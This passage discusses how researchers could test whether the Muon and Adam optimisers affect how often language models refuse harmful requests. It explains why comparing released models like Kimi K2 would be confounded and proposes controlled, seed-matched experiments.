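Developers have already used Muon to train very large models. The best known is Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Qu and colleagues, Moonshot pretrained it with MuonClip, a variant of Muon. Most other open models were trained with Adam, so one could give Kimi K2 and an Adam-trained model the same harmful requests and compare how often they refuse.

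The result would reveal very little about the optimisers. The two models would have learned from different text, and the amount of dangerous or misleading material in it could affect their answers. They would also have different architectures and sizes. Most importantly, they would have had different safety training after pretraining, with different examples, rewards and ideas about what a model should refuse. Any of these differences could easily have a larger effect than the optimiser.

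Collecting more models would help only a little. The GLM-4.5 models, from another Chinese developer, also used Muon, so a researcher could compare a group of Muon models with a group of Adam models. But companies do not choose optimisers at random. Those that adopted Muon early may have other things in common, such as their data or refusal policies, and the comparison could not separate the effects of these from the effect of the optimiser. The researcher also could not estimate the effect of chance, because developers normally release one model from each large pretraining run, not several copies trained with different seeds.

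The two 561-million-weight models that Qu and colleagues pretrained are a better starting point, because they share a design and training data and have similar scores. Researchers could pretrain several such pairs with different seeds, match each pair on loss and give both models the same safety training. They could then compare how the models refuse unfamiliar requests and measure how quickly the refusals disappear under further fine-tuning. Each model would need safety training with Adam and, separately, with Muon, because using only one optimiser would favour the model pretrained with it.
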